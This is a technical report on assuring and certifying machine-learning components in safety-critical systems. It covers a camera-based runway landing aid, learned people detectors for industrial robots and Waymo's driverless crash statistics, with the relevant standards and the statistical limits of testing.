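The developers first define the operating domain, which for the landing aid includes the weather, the time of day, the type of runway and the range of positions from which an aircraft may approach. Later guarantees hold only inside this domain. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a list of named conditions may miss aspects that are hard to put into words, and they suggest supplementing it with an automatic analysis of many unlabelled images. This analysis can pick up patterns that nobody thought to list, but the resulting description is harder for people to interpret.

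Next, the developers derive requirements for the data and collect it. Suppose they divide distance, height and sideways position into ten steps each, and want images from fifty runways in five kinds of weather at five times of day. That makes 1.25 million combinations, so even 100,000 images would leave at least 92 per cent of them without an image. No realistic budget would cover them all, so the developers have to argue that the network will also work in the missing combinations.

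They then divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare networks and settings, which they may do many times. They do not use the test set until they have chosen one network. A separate test set is needed because a network could memorise its training images, and developers who keep adjusting a network until it does well on the validation images end up fitting it to those too. All the images from one approach, or better still from one airport, must go in the same set. If neighbouring frames of one video landed in different sets, the test would partly measure how well the network remembers its training images.

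Before training starts, the developers decide how to measure errors, which types of network to try and how to choose among them. They then train the networks as described earlier for the factory arm's network. They run the chosen network on the test set, study the images it got wrong and report these failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. They also test how the output changes when they blur or cover parts of the image.

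The developers then have to move the network to the aircraft's computer, and the version that flies may differ from the one that passed the test. Flaherty reports in *Getting to trust AI* that aircraft products of this kind need 2 to 5 trillion operations per second for each camera, with numbers stored in 8 bits. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.4137 becomes about 0.4141, and millions of such changes can add up. The developers therefore test the converted network again on the aircraft's hardware, where they also measure its running time and memory use.

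Graphics processors, which run most neural networks, can be an obstacle to certification because their makers bring out a new design about every 18 months and treat much of the documentation as a trade secret. Flaherty describes one processor with 650 kilobytes of hidden code that controls the chip's power management, among other things. An assessor cannot establish how such a chip will react to heat or cold without the maker's full cooperation. The current advice is to use programmable chips whose configuration the developers can document themselves.

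The last step for the learned component is an independent check that the developers used the data properly and that the data covered the operating domain. Engineers then return to the conventional process and test the complete system against its original requirements.

Once the aircraft is in service, somebody has to watch for conditions that no longer match the data. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The landing aid's first safeguard is an onboard detector that flags images unlike those for which the guarantees hold, but Balduzzi and colleagues include examples of unsuitable images that it let through.

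### What 100,000 test images can establish

The statistical basis of learning assurance is generalisation, which means that a network does about as well on new images as on those used to develop it. This is easiest to quantify for the test set. An image counts as wrong if the network's estimate of the runway's position is off by more than a fixed tolerance. If the test has n images, q is the share the network gets wrong in the test, and p is the share it would get wrong in operation.

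By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability from 1963, the chance that q comes out lower than p by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

p ≤ q + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 100,000 images and δ = 0.001, the added term is √(6.91 / 200,000), or about 0.0059. If the network got 1 per cent of the test images wrong, the developers could be 99.9 per cent confident that its true error rate is at most 1.59 per cent. The method is attractive because it doesn't require them to understand the network's inner workings, which nobody can interpret.

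The bound also shows why the test set has to be kept out of development. If the developers use the same images to choose among k networks, 1/δ becomes k/δ. With 1,000 candidates, the added term rises only to 0.83 percentage points. But training is, in effect, a choice among all the networks that the weights could form. A million weights of 32 bits each can form 2 to the power 32,000,000 networks, so for a score on the training images the added term would be more than 1,000 percentage points, making the bound useless. Mathematicians have found sharper bounds for training data. Balduzzi and colleagues use a general bound of this kind, in which the gap between the error in development and the error in operation shrinks as the data grow, but they call generalisation a complex topic, particularly for neural networks.

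Aviation's safety targets are far stricter. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. For the smallest single-engine aircraft, the limit is nearer once in a million. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 0.59 per cent, the lowest the formula can establish with 100,000 images, the system would get about 210 of them wrong every hour.

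Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly loose bound when errors are rare. If the network makes no mistakes in the test, a direct calculation gives a tighter one of about ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.007 per cent. This still allows about two and a half wrong images an hour. The developers would need some 250 trillion test images without an error to show by testing alone that wrong images occur less than once in a billion hours.

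All of these figures hold only if the test images are independent, meaning that an error on one does not make an error on another more likely. Video frames from the same approach are not independent, because a network that struggles with a runway's faded markings will probably struggle for much of that approach. If an approach lasts three minutes, it yields 1,800 frames, and 100,000 frames come from only 56 approaches. The safe way to apply the formula is to count approaches instead of frames, and with n = 56 the added term is 25 percentage points. If several of the approaches were to the same runway on the same afternoon, they are not fully independent either, and 56 is still too high.

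The test images must also show different conditions in the same proportions as in real operation. A network that fails in low sun may score well if the developers took most of the images at noon. The formula cannot correct for this, so the guarantee depends on the judgement used to define the domain and collect the data.

The FAA project's test flights illustrate how little statistical evidence flying can provide. On 31 March 2021 the system flew eighteen approaches in two flights in Florida, some of them in difficult light. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well and that they understood the failures. According to the company's press release, carried by AVweb (2022), it also recognised runways that were not in its training data. Such flights help find faults, but even eighteen perfect approaches would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than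 about 15 per cent of similar approaches.

### Many frames and a second sensor

A wrong position from a single image does not crash an aircraft, and the designers rely on this to reduce the failure rate. The position derived from each image goes into a filter, a conventional program that predicts the aircraft's position from its recent motion and combines the prediction with the new measurement. If one image puts the aircraft 80 m to the left of where it was a tenth of a second earlier, the filter can give that measurement very little weight.

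The network's errors tend to carry over from one frame to the next, because a reflection on a wet runway that causes an error in one frame will still be there in the next. Suppose that the network is wrong on 0.6 per cent of images and that the filter fails only after five errors in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.006 to the fifth power, or about eight in a trillion. But if errors typically last two seconds, each one spans twenty frames, and five in a row are almost as likely as one. Filters are also worst at detecting steady errors, because these look like the smooth path of an aircraft that is somewhere else. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured how long the network's errors persist and accounted for this in their analysis of the filter.

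A second sensor of a different kind would help more. Suppose the camera system and a satellite navigation receiver each give badly wrong guidance on one approach in 10,000. If they fail independently, both are wrong on one approach in 100 million, and the error would go unnoticed only if the two wrong answers also agreed. Engineers can justify multiplying the rates only if no single fault, such as a wrong runway coordinate in a shared database, can make both systems fail.

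The FAA project aimed in part to find out whether the landing aid's camera could serve as a backup when satellite navigation is jammed, spoofed or out of service. In those situations there is nothing left to compare the camera with, so the combined figure no longer applies. The system would then depend on the pilot looking out of the window, which is reasonable for an aid used in good visibility but not for a fully autonomous aircraft.

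### Process evidence and the finished product

A company could complete every step of the W and still produce an unsafe network, for example because nobody thought of snow ploughs when defining the domain. Critics of approval by process would prefer claims about the product itself. FAA and NASA researchers have been considering an alternative route to approval based on such claims, called Overarching Properties, which requires evidence of three properties. Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour captures what people need from it. Correctness means that the system behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the description requires does no unacceptable harm.

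*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these properties to a hypothetical but demanding case. After touchdown, neural networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centre line, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. Paul and colleagues assume DAL A to subject their argument to the strictest examination. They think existing standards may be inadequate for such systems and that analysing a network in isolation is not enough. A safety argument has to connect the network's accuracy, robustness and data with the hazards to the whole aircraft. They partly address this by placing requirements on the conventional software that receives the network's output.

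Innocuity is the difficult property to show for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that recognise the runway from those that might respond to something irrelevant. The argument therefore has to limit what a bad output can do. Paul and colleagues still need process evidence to support their premises, namely facts about how the developers chose the data and trained and tested the network. Much of this would come from a process like the W. They find the results promising and say the method needs further work.

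EASA has an answer to the basic objection, though it does not address Paul and colleagues directly. It holds that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it, so evidence about the process is also evidence about the product. EASA also asks for tests of the finished network, a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring in service. It insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations.

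This is a fair defence of the W, which does include tests of the network that will fly. But neither a careful process nor a practical amount of testing can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Although conventional airborne software has no measured failure rate either, regulators have decades of experience with it, and they do not yet have that experience with learning assurance. Until they do, learning assurance is likely to be best suited to systems whose missed or wrong outputs leave a pilot no worse off than before.

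### Draft rules in late 2026

EASA ties its guidance to how work is divided between people and machines. In the scheme it presented in September 2026, a Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make some decisions or take actions themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The landing aid counts as Level 1 when it advises a pilot. These levels are separate from the DALs, since a system that only gives advice can still cause serious harm if a pilot follows wrong advice.

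EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, covering Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. The agency describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive, and notes that it can refer to them in individual certification projects. Applicants therefore know roughly what EASA will ask, but have no settled way to satisfy the agency. EASA has also managed an EU-funded research project on practical methods for judging whether data are complete and whether a network generalises.

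EASA published the first text from its formal rulemaking, a proposal called NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Separately, on 3 June 2026, it issued a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

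The industry standard has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation in the US and Europe, set up a joint group on AI in 2019. In April 2021 the group published a statement of concerns about the gaps that machine learning exposes in existing standards. That year it expected to finish the standard meant to fill those gaps, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, by the end of 2022. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a draft for comment in August 2025, and that same month SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, and according to the group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, ED-324 is still a draft and the target is now 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

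The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 but has no finished rules for learned components either. Both runway studies it sponsored carry a notice that they are not FAA policy.

### The first candidate for approval

No airborne neural network with a safety-critical function appears to have been certified for civil aircraft. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that there was none. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still describes AI that assists aircrew as under exploration and names no approved product.

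The closest candidate, PilotEye, also comes from Daedalean, but it looks for other aircraft instead of runways. Daedalean developed it with the American avionics maker Avidyne. It uses cameras to detect traffic that other equipment can miss, such as gliders and drones without transponders. It warns the pilot, who decides what to do. AIN (2025) reported that the companies were seeking approval at DAL C, the middle of the five levels, for PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista.

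Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. EASA's AI programme manager later thought that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No approval seems to have been publicly announced by early October 2026, almost five years after the application.

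## A people detector as the safety function of an industrial robot

PilotEye warns a pilot, who can look outside before acting. A detector that stops a factory arm when a person comes near sends its output straight to the motors, so no one can check it first. Engineers call this kind of stop a safety function, meaning a function whose failure raises the risk of injury. On the factory arm described earlier, a distance sensor and a relay performed the safety function regardless of what the network did. The drawback for the owner was that the sensor also stopped the arm for every passing trolley. The obvious remedy is to let a neural network that recognises people perform the safety function.

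### Sensors that react to any object

A light curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams between two posts. If anything blocks a beam, a circuit cuts the power to the arm. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers often draw two zones around the arm, so that it slows down when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner one. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a safety scanner from the German maker SICK for use outdoors, where sensors must also work in fog, rain and snow.

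Cameras have also been used in this role before. Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* describes a product from Pilz, another German maker of safety equipment, that signals when an object enters a defined three-dimensional zone. But like the light curtain and the scanner, SafetyEYE reacts to objects in general, not specifically to people.

A learned detector instead uses a network trained on labelled images to mark the people in each camera image, and an ordinary program checks whether any of them are inside a zone. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, are building such systems. According to the institute's *Person and Object Detection*, the robot slows or stops only when a person approaches, and keeps working when another machine does.

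### Failure rates for parts, process for designs

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its safety functions working correctly. A light curtain can fail because a part wears out, for example when the contacts of a relay weld together. Engineers call this a random hardware fault, and they can estimate its rate from tests and service records of thousands of identical relays. A light curtain can also fail because its designer made a mistake, such as writing a program that ignores one beam after a restart. This is a systematic fault, and every copy has it from the first day. Developers can't look up a rate for it, so they try to prevent it with reviews, coding rules and independent tests, which become stricter as the consequences of failure grow.

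IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery control systems, uses Performance Levels (PL) a to e. SIL 2 and PL d correspond to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours. A failure is dangerous if the arm would keep moving when it should stop, so a broken sensor that stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count.

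Designers reach such rates by duplicating parts. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The designers install two, either of which can cut the power, and the machine tests both once a day. The machine loses its ability to stop only if both fail on the same day, which happens at a rate of (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. However, a power surge could weld both relays at once. If 2 per cent of relay failures have a shared cause like this, they add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is nearly all of the remaining risk.

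### One miss in 60 million approaches

Suppose that people approach the arm 60 times an hour and that a learned detector misses 1 approach in 10,000. It fails 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 times an hour, or about once a week if the arm runs day and night. That is 6,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2 and PL d, which is 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. To get down to that limit, the detector could miss only about 1 approach in 60 million.

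To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need about 180 million independent approaches without a miss. At 60 an hour, one machine would take some 340 years to collect them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, nevertheless recommends this kind of reasoning. Its identical Indian edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), bases the size of the test database for a human detector on the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

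This comparison shows only the scale of the gap, because the standards' failure rates describe hardware faults. A missed person is closer to a systematic fault. The network's weights do not wear out, and its misses look random only because people arrive in different clothes, postures and light. TR 5469 describes extending hardware-style statistics to this situation as relatively novel. A miss also does not always cause an injury, since the person may notice the arm and step back.

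The size of the gap also depends on how often people approach the robot. IEC 61508 has a separate scale, measured in failures per use, for safety functions needed no more than once a year. SIL 2 on that scale allows up to 1 failure in 100 uses, so a detector that misses 1 approach in 10,000 would easily qualify. But the scale doesn't apply to an arm that shares its floor with workers, because the arm needs its safety function all day.

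### Misses on successive frames

A camera may take 25 frames a second, so the detector gets many chances to find each person. But as with the runway camera, errors on successive frames are not independent, so the extra frames may help very little.

Suppose that the detector misses a person on about 1 frame in 1,000 on average, but that all the misses come from 1 approach in 1,000. On that approach, someone in dark overalls is crouching in front of a dark press, and the detector misses them on 99 per cent of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a person on ten frames in a row would be practically zero. Here it is 0.001 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10,000. Waiting for fifty frames lowers it only to about 6 in 10,000 and takes two seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m.

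Measuring only the share of missed frames would not reveal this, so the developers have to count missed approaches and test with enough crouching people in dark overalls.

A second detector, like the second relay, can fail at the same time as the first. If two detectors each miss 1 approach in 10,000 and share a tenth of those misses, both fail on about 1 approach in 100,000, which is 600 times the limit for the busy arm. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well share more than a tenth of their misses.

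TR 5469 therefore recommends making redundant detectors as different as possible, with separate teams, labelling rules, training data and types of sensor. A safety argument that relies on two networks also has to show that they have no common causes of failure. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS have built a monitor that looks for individual body parts, so that it can find someone who is mostly hidden behind a machine. The monitor and the detector it checks look for different things, but both use images, so a dirty lens or a dark corner could make both fail.

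### No definition of "person" in pixels

A laser scanner may be required to detect any object at least 70 mm wide, roughly the width of a lower leg, so its requirements don't need to define a person. A technician can check the detection with a cylinder of that width. The requirement doesn't distinguish people from trolleys, pallets or stray cardboard, which makes it easy to write and test but also causes unnecessary stops.

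The learned detector is meant to avoid those stops, so it must tell people from everything else, and it can learn to do so only from its labelled images. In 2016, IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* illustrated the risk with orange safety shirts. If everyone in the training images wears one, the network may learn to recognise the shirts rather than the people. It would then do very well on test images from the same factory but miss a visitor in a grey suit.

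The requirement is hard to state completely, even in words. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian, and raises the question of how to define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. The same question applies to the international standard for sensors that protect people. According to BSI, the British standards body, sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as the people using them.

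In the same passage, TR 5469 suggests a way around the problem. Existing sensor standards break the detection of a person into smaller functions that engineers can measure, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels or measuring points. This works whether or not the software is learned. One of TR 5469's worked examples is a driverless warehouse truck with cameras. A neural network turns the camera images into a depth image, which gives a distance for each point. Ordinary software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and, if necessary, stops the truck.

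Each pixel of the depth network's output has a correct value, because engineers can measure the true distance by other means. This recovers much of the missing specification. But a truck that stops for anything too close also stops for trolleys, so the owner loses the advantage of recognising people. The developers still have to show that the distances are right in scenes they never photographed, such as ones with a glass door or a wet floor.

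The missing specification also makes repairs harder. If the cameras record the image that led to a miss, an investigator can reproduce the failure, but retraining the network to fix it may cause errors elsewhere. TR 5469 adds that engineers cannot test such a measure against each risk separately, which they could do in an ordinary program. Heat maps that highlight the parts of a network behind a decision can help investigators find a cause, but according to TR 5469 they do not justify a claim of safety, because unexplained processing elsewhere in the network can invalidate the explanation.

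### What the standards contain

In 2024, TR 5469 noted that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. The software part of IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition, mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. This does not settle whether a network can be used to detect people, and the standard's committees are reviewing that entry.

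ISO 13849 describes how to design and validate the safety-related parts of a control system, but not how to judge a function learned from training data. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, tried to apply it to a camera that recognises authorised people at the entrance to a dangerous area. They found limited guidance in ISO 13849 and in the general risk-assessment standard ISO 12100, and no universal standard that explicitly governs learned safety functions. They filled the gaps with methods from a standard for AI in road vehicles. In a controlled setting with a small group of people, their best version classified 97 per cent of cases correctly. Some of the errors would only have locked out an authorised person, but the result is still far from one dangerous error in millions.

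ISO 13849's poor fit with a learned people detector is better explained by a missing requirement: the standard's validation methods assume that somebody has written down what the safety function must do. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson explain the poor fit partly by saying that a learned system may give different outputs for identical inputs, but a network with fixed weights on suitable hardware does not.

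ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. It relies on ISO 13849 and related standards for the reliability of a robot's safety functions, so a maker who wants to use a learned detector under ISO 10218 faces the same difficulty. The German rail project safe.trAIn (2025) found a similar problem with driverless trains. A SIL requirement is the same whether or not a system uses AI, but the project found no generally accepted method in the standards for showing that AI meets it.

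TR 5469 gives engineers a way to sort the cases, though it does not contain such a recipe either. They first ask how the AI is used. At Usage Level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside the safety function, as the people detector does. At Level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the machine needs the safety function. At Level D, the engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so well that the AI has no effect on safety.

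A technology's class depends on how well existing methods apply to it. Class I technology meets existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known. The network in the warehouse truck is Level A1, and it is Class II because engineers can name methods for each property it needs, such as robustness and verifiability. A developer still has to show that the methods work well enough in the actual product.

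Many of the methods concern data. The developers check that every hazard they identified has matching images, that the test images cover the reasonable variations of each hazard, and that small changes to an image do not change the result. They cannot cover every combination of conditions, so for medium demands TR 5469 suggests covering every pair of relevant conditions. Suppose that posture, clothing, lighting and seven other attributes have five values each. They form nearly 10 million combinations but only 1,125 pairs, and a single scene covers 45 pairs at once. A few dozen well-chosen kinds of scene can therefore be enough to cover every pair. However, the test may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as crouching, dark overalls and a flickering lamp.

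TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1 entered the work programme as a new project in May 2024. According to the project page for part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Part 3 then still needed further approval before publication. The specification is planned to include both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines. Until it is finished, a maker and an assessor have to agree case by case on what evidence is enough.

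### Whether to admit learning at all

Before TR 5469 appeared, Pilz summarized the argument for keeping machine learning out of safety functions. It told the trade magazine Computer&AUTOMATION that AI is a "black box" whose decisions people can neither reliably predict nor fully trace, while every reaction of a safety system must be justified. For the busy arm, an assessor who can't check the network's reasoning would instead need evidence from about 180 million approaches, which no manufacturer is likely to have. Fraunhofer IKS, which develops people detectors, also acknowledges that technical and legislative challenges prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings.

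The case for allowing machine learning in the safety function starts from the weaknesses of conventional protection. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník describes technicians who remove one half of a fence's safety lock and fix it permanently to the other half, so the machine runs as if the gate were closed while people work inside. Someone may also lock the gate without noticing a colleague behind the machine. Laser barriers can stop production because of a passing cart or a drop of water. The article supports a product meant to solve these problems and gives no figures on how often they occur.

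The argument is still serious. Suppose annoyed workers switch off a laser scanner for 1 hour in 100. With 60 approaches an hour, this leaves an average of 0.6 approaches an hour unprotected, 100 times as many as the learned detector misses. The scanner's certificate doesn't account for those hours. Functional safety requires engineers to consider foreseeable misuse, but they would normally respond by making the scanner harder to switch off, and the workers would still have the same reason to try.

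A factory can also use both a learned detector and a conventional scanner. The detector slows the arm when it recognises a person several metres away, and the scanner stops the arm when any object comes close. If the detector misses someone, the scanner can still stop the arm when they come close. Trolleys can pass at a distance without slowing production. In TR 5469's scheme, the learned detector would be at Level C, provided that the arm is acceptably safe without it. This seems the most defensible use of a people detector for now, because the certified failure rate is that of the scanner, which engineers know how to assess.

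Pilz keeps machine learning out of the safety function for now, but in Computer&AUTOMATION's *Industrial AI at SPS*, it predicted that AI-based detection and tracking would become a basic part of detecting people safely. It also noted that EU law would require an outside body to assess such systems. That body would need a benchmark for "good enough", which Markus Borg, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, called the big question in RISE's *The How and Why important for AI system certification*.

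### Two certified products

At least one company says it has already certified a learned safety function. In early 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced that its camera sensor NeuraSafe had met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) calls it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to TÜV and reports that the AI tells people apart from carts and material. A robot can slow down when somebody enters an orange zone and stop when they enter a red one. CPI Worldwide's general description of Invanta's technology mentions a computing unit with a neural network that analyses the video.

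This detector is the strongest public candidate for a certified safety function that is learned. SIL 1 is the lowest level, with a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If the upper limit applied to missed people, a detector on the busy arm could miss only about 1 approach in 6 million. Invanta's announcement includes no miss rate, test results or list of the conditions the certificate covers. An assessor can check the camera, the computer and the code that runs the network by conventional methods, and those parts could meet SIL 1 even if the network often missed people. The certificate is much more significant if the assessor also set a limit on missed people and tested the network against it.

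The MR-1, a robot arm from the American company Mantis Robotics, has a higher rating. According to the company's statement *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (24 February 2026), the arm moves at up to 10 m/s without a fence, and all 47 of its safety functions are certified to PL d. SGS Fimko, the Finnish branch of a large testing company, issued the certificate. Mantis credits "Physical AI" with removing the trade-off between safety and speed, so a reader could easily conclude that SGS Fimko had certified a learned detector.

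The details suggest that the safety function does not depend on a learned people detector. Mantis Robotics describes it as "range-based object detection" that monitors for "dynamic objects". Measuring the range to an object does not require learning, and an ordinary program can find moving objects by comparing successive distance measurements. The description does not require the arm to recognise a person, so its makers could have specified and tested the function much like that of a laser scanner. The trade article *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* attributes the robot's awareness of its surroundings to AI, but says a separate platform, SafetyCore, runs the range-based detection. *Mantis Robotics fenceless dual-arm industrial robot* (Payne, 2026) calls SafetyCore a "reflex system".

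Mantis could still use a trained network to calculate the distances, as the warehouse truck in TR 5469 does, and a marketing phrase like "reflex system" is weak evidence about the software. The certificate's technical annex, or a description of how SafetyCore turns sensor signals into distances, would show whether it does. Based on the public evidence, though, SGS Fimko probably certified a conventional system. Other companies are also removing fences without using systems that recognise people. Sensory Robotics (2026) announced a UL-certified system that measures distances with light pulses and stops an existing robot if "someone or something" gets too close.

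## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

A factory is unlikely to collect the 180 million approaches needed to show that a people detector is reliable enough for a busy robot arm, but the largest fleet of driverless cars now covers 180 million miles in about a year. If the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles and hurt few people, a regulator might accept that record instead of a prediction of what they will do.

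### Three divided by the rate

Suppose that a fleet has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile it drives. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A fleet with a death rate of r per mile or higher has at most a 5 per cent chance of driving 3/r miles without a death. If a fleet has driven that far without one, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below r. The same formula, with images in place of miles, gave the bound for the runway camera's error-free test.

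In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without causing a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

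Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred, showing this would take about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is much harder still to demonstrate. It would take three divided by 10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, hours of operation, which is about 34 years for ten thousand machines running day and night. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued on similar grounds that nobody can establish such reliability for software by running it. Mileage is worth discussing for cars because human drivers set a far easier target. At an average of 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3 million hours, over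 300 times the aviation limit.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a failure-free record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor has no other information and starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T miles without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a chance of T/(T + S) that the next S miles will also be failure-free. After 100 million failure-free miles, the chance of another 100 million is therefore only one half. To justify more confidence than that, the assessor needs some other reason to think the system is safe.

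### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless ride-hailing service. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes in those miles, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

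| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo reported the percentage reductions, and the crash counts are calculated from those percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts. They treat the human crash rate as known, which is nearly true because people have driven so many more miles. They account only for chance, not for any error from using the wrong human rate.

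Waymo's own staff did this analysis, using methods from their peer-reviewed papers. The most recent paper, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, injury crashes fell by 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent for cyclists and 96 per cent at intersections. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the analysis uses crash reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires from every operator, and Waymo publishes its mileage for each small area of each city. NHTSA does not require operators to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, completed in December 2025, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote that Waymo was the only company they knew of that had released enough data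 for a rigorous analysis.

Insurance claims give a partly independent check. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the results as 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of people's cars explains little of the difference.

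*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, and covers every company that files reports. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes shrinks. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up about 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8 per cent of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes make up 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers and 48 per cent of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that its results for intersections agree with those based on mileage, but its method cannot show whether the cars crash less often overall.

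### Building the human benchmark

The human rates come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because their comparison leaves out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. The resulting human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

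People also fail to report many crashes, whereas Waymo must report every known injury. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers multiply the human figure by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They apply no correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

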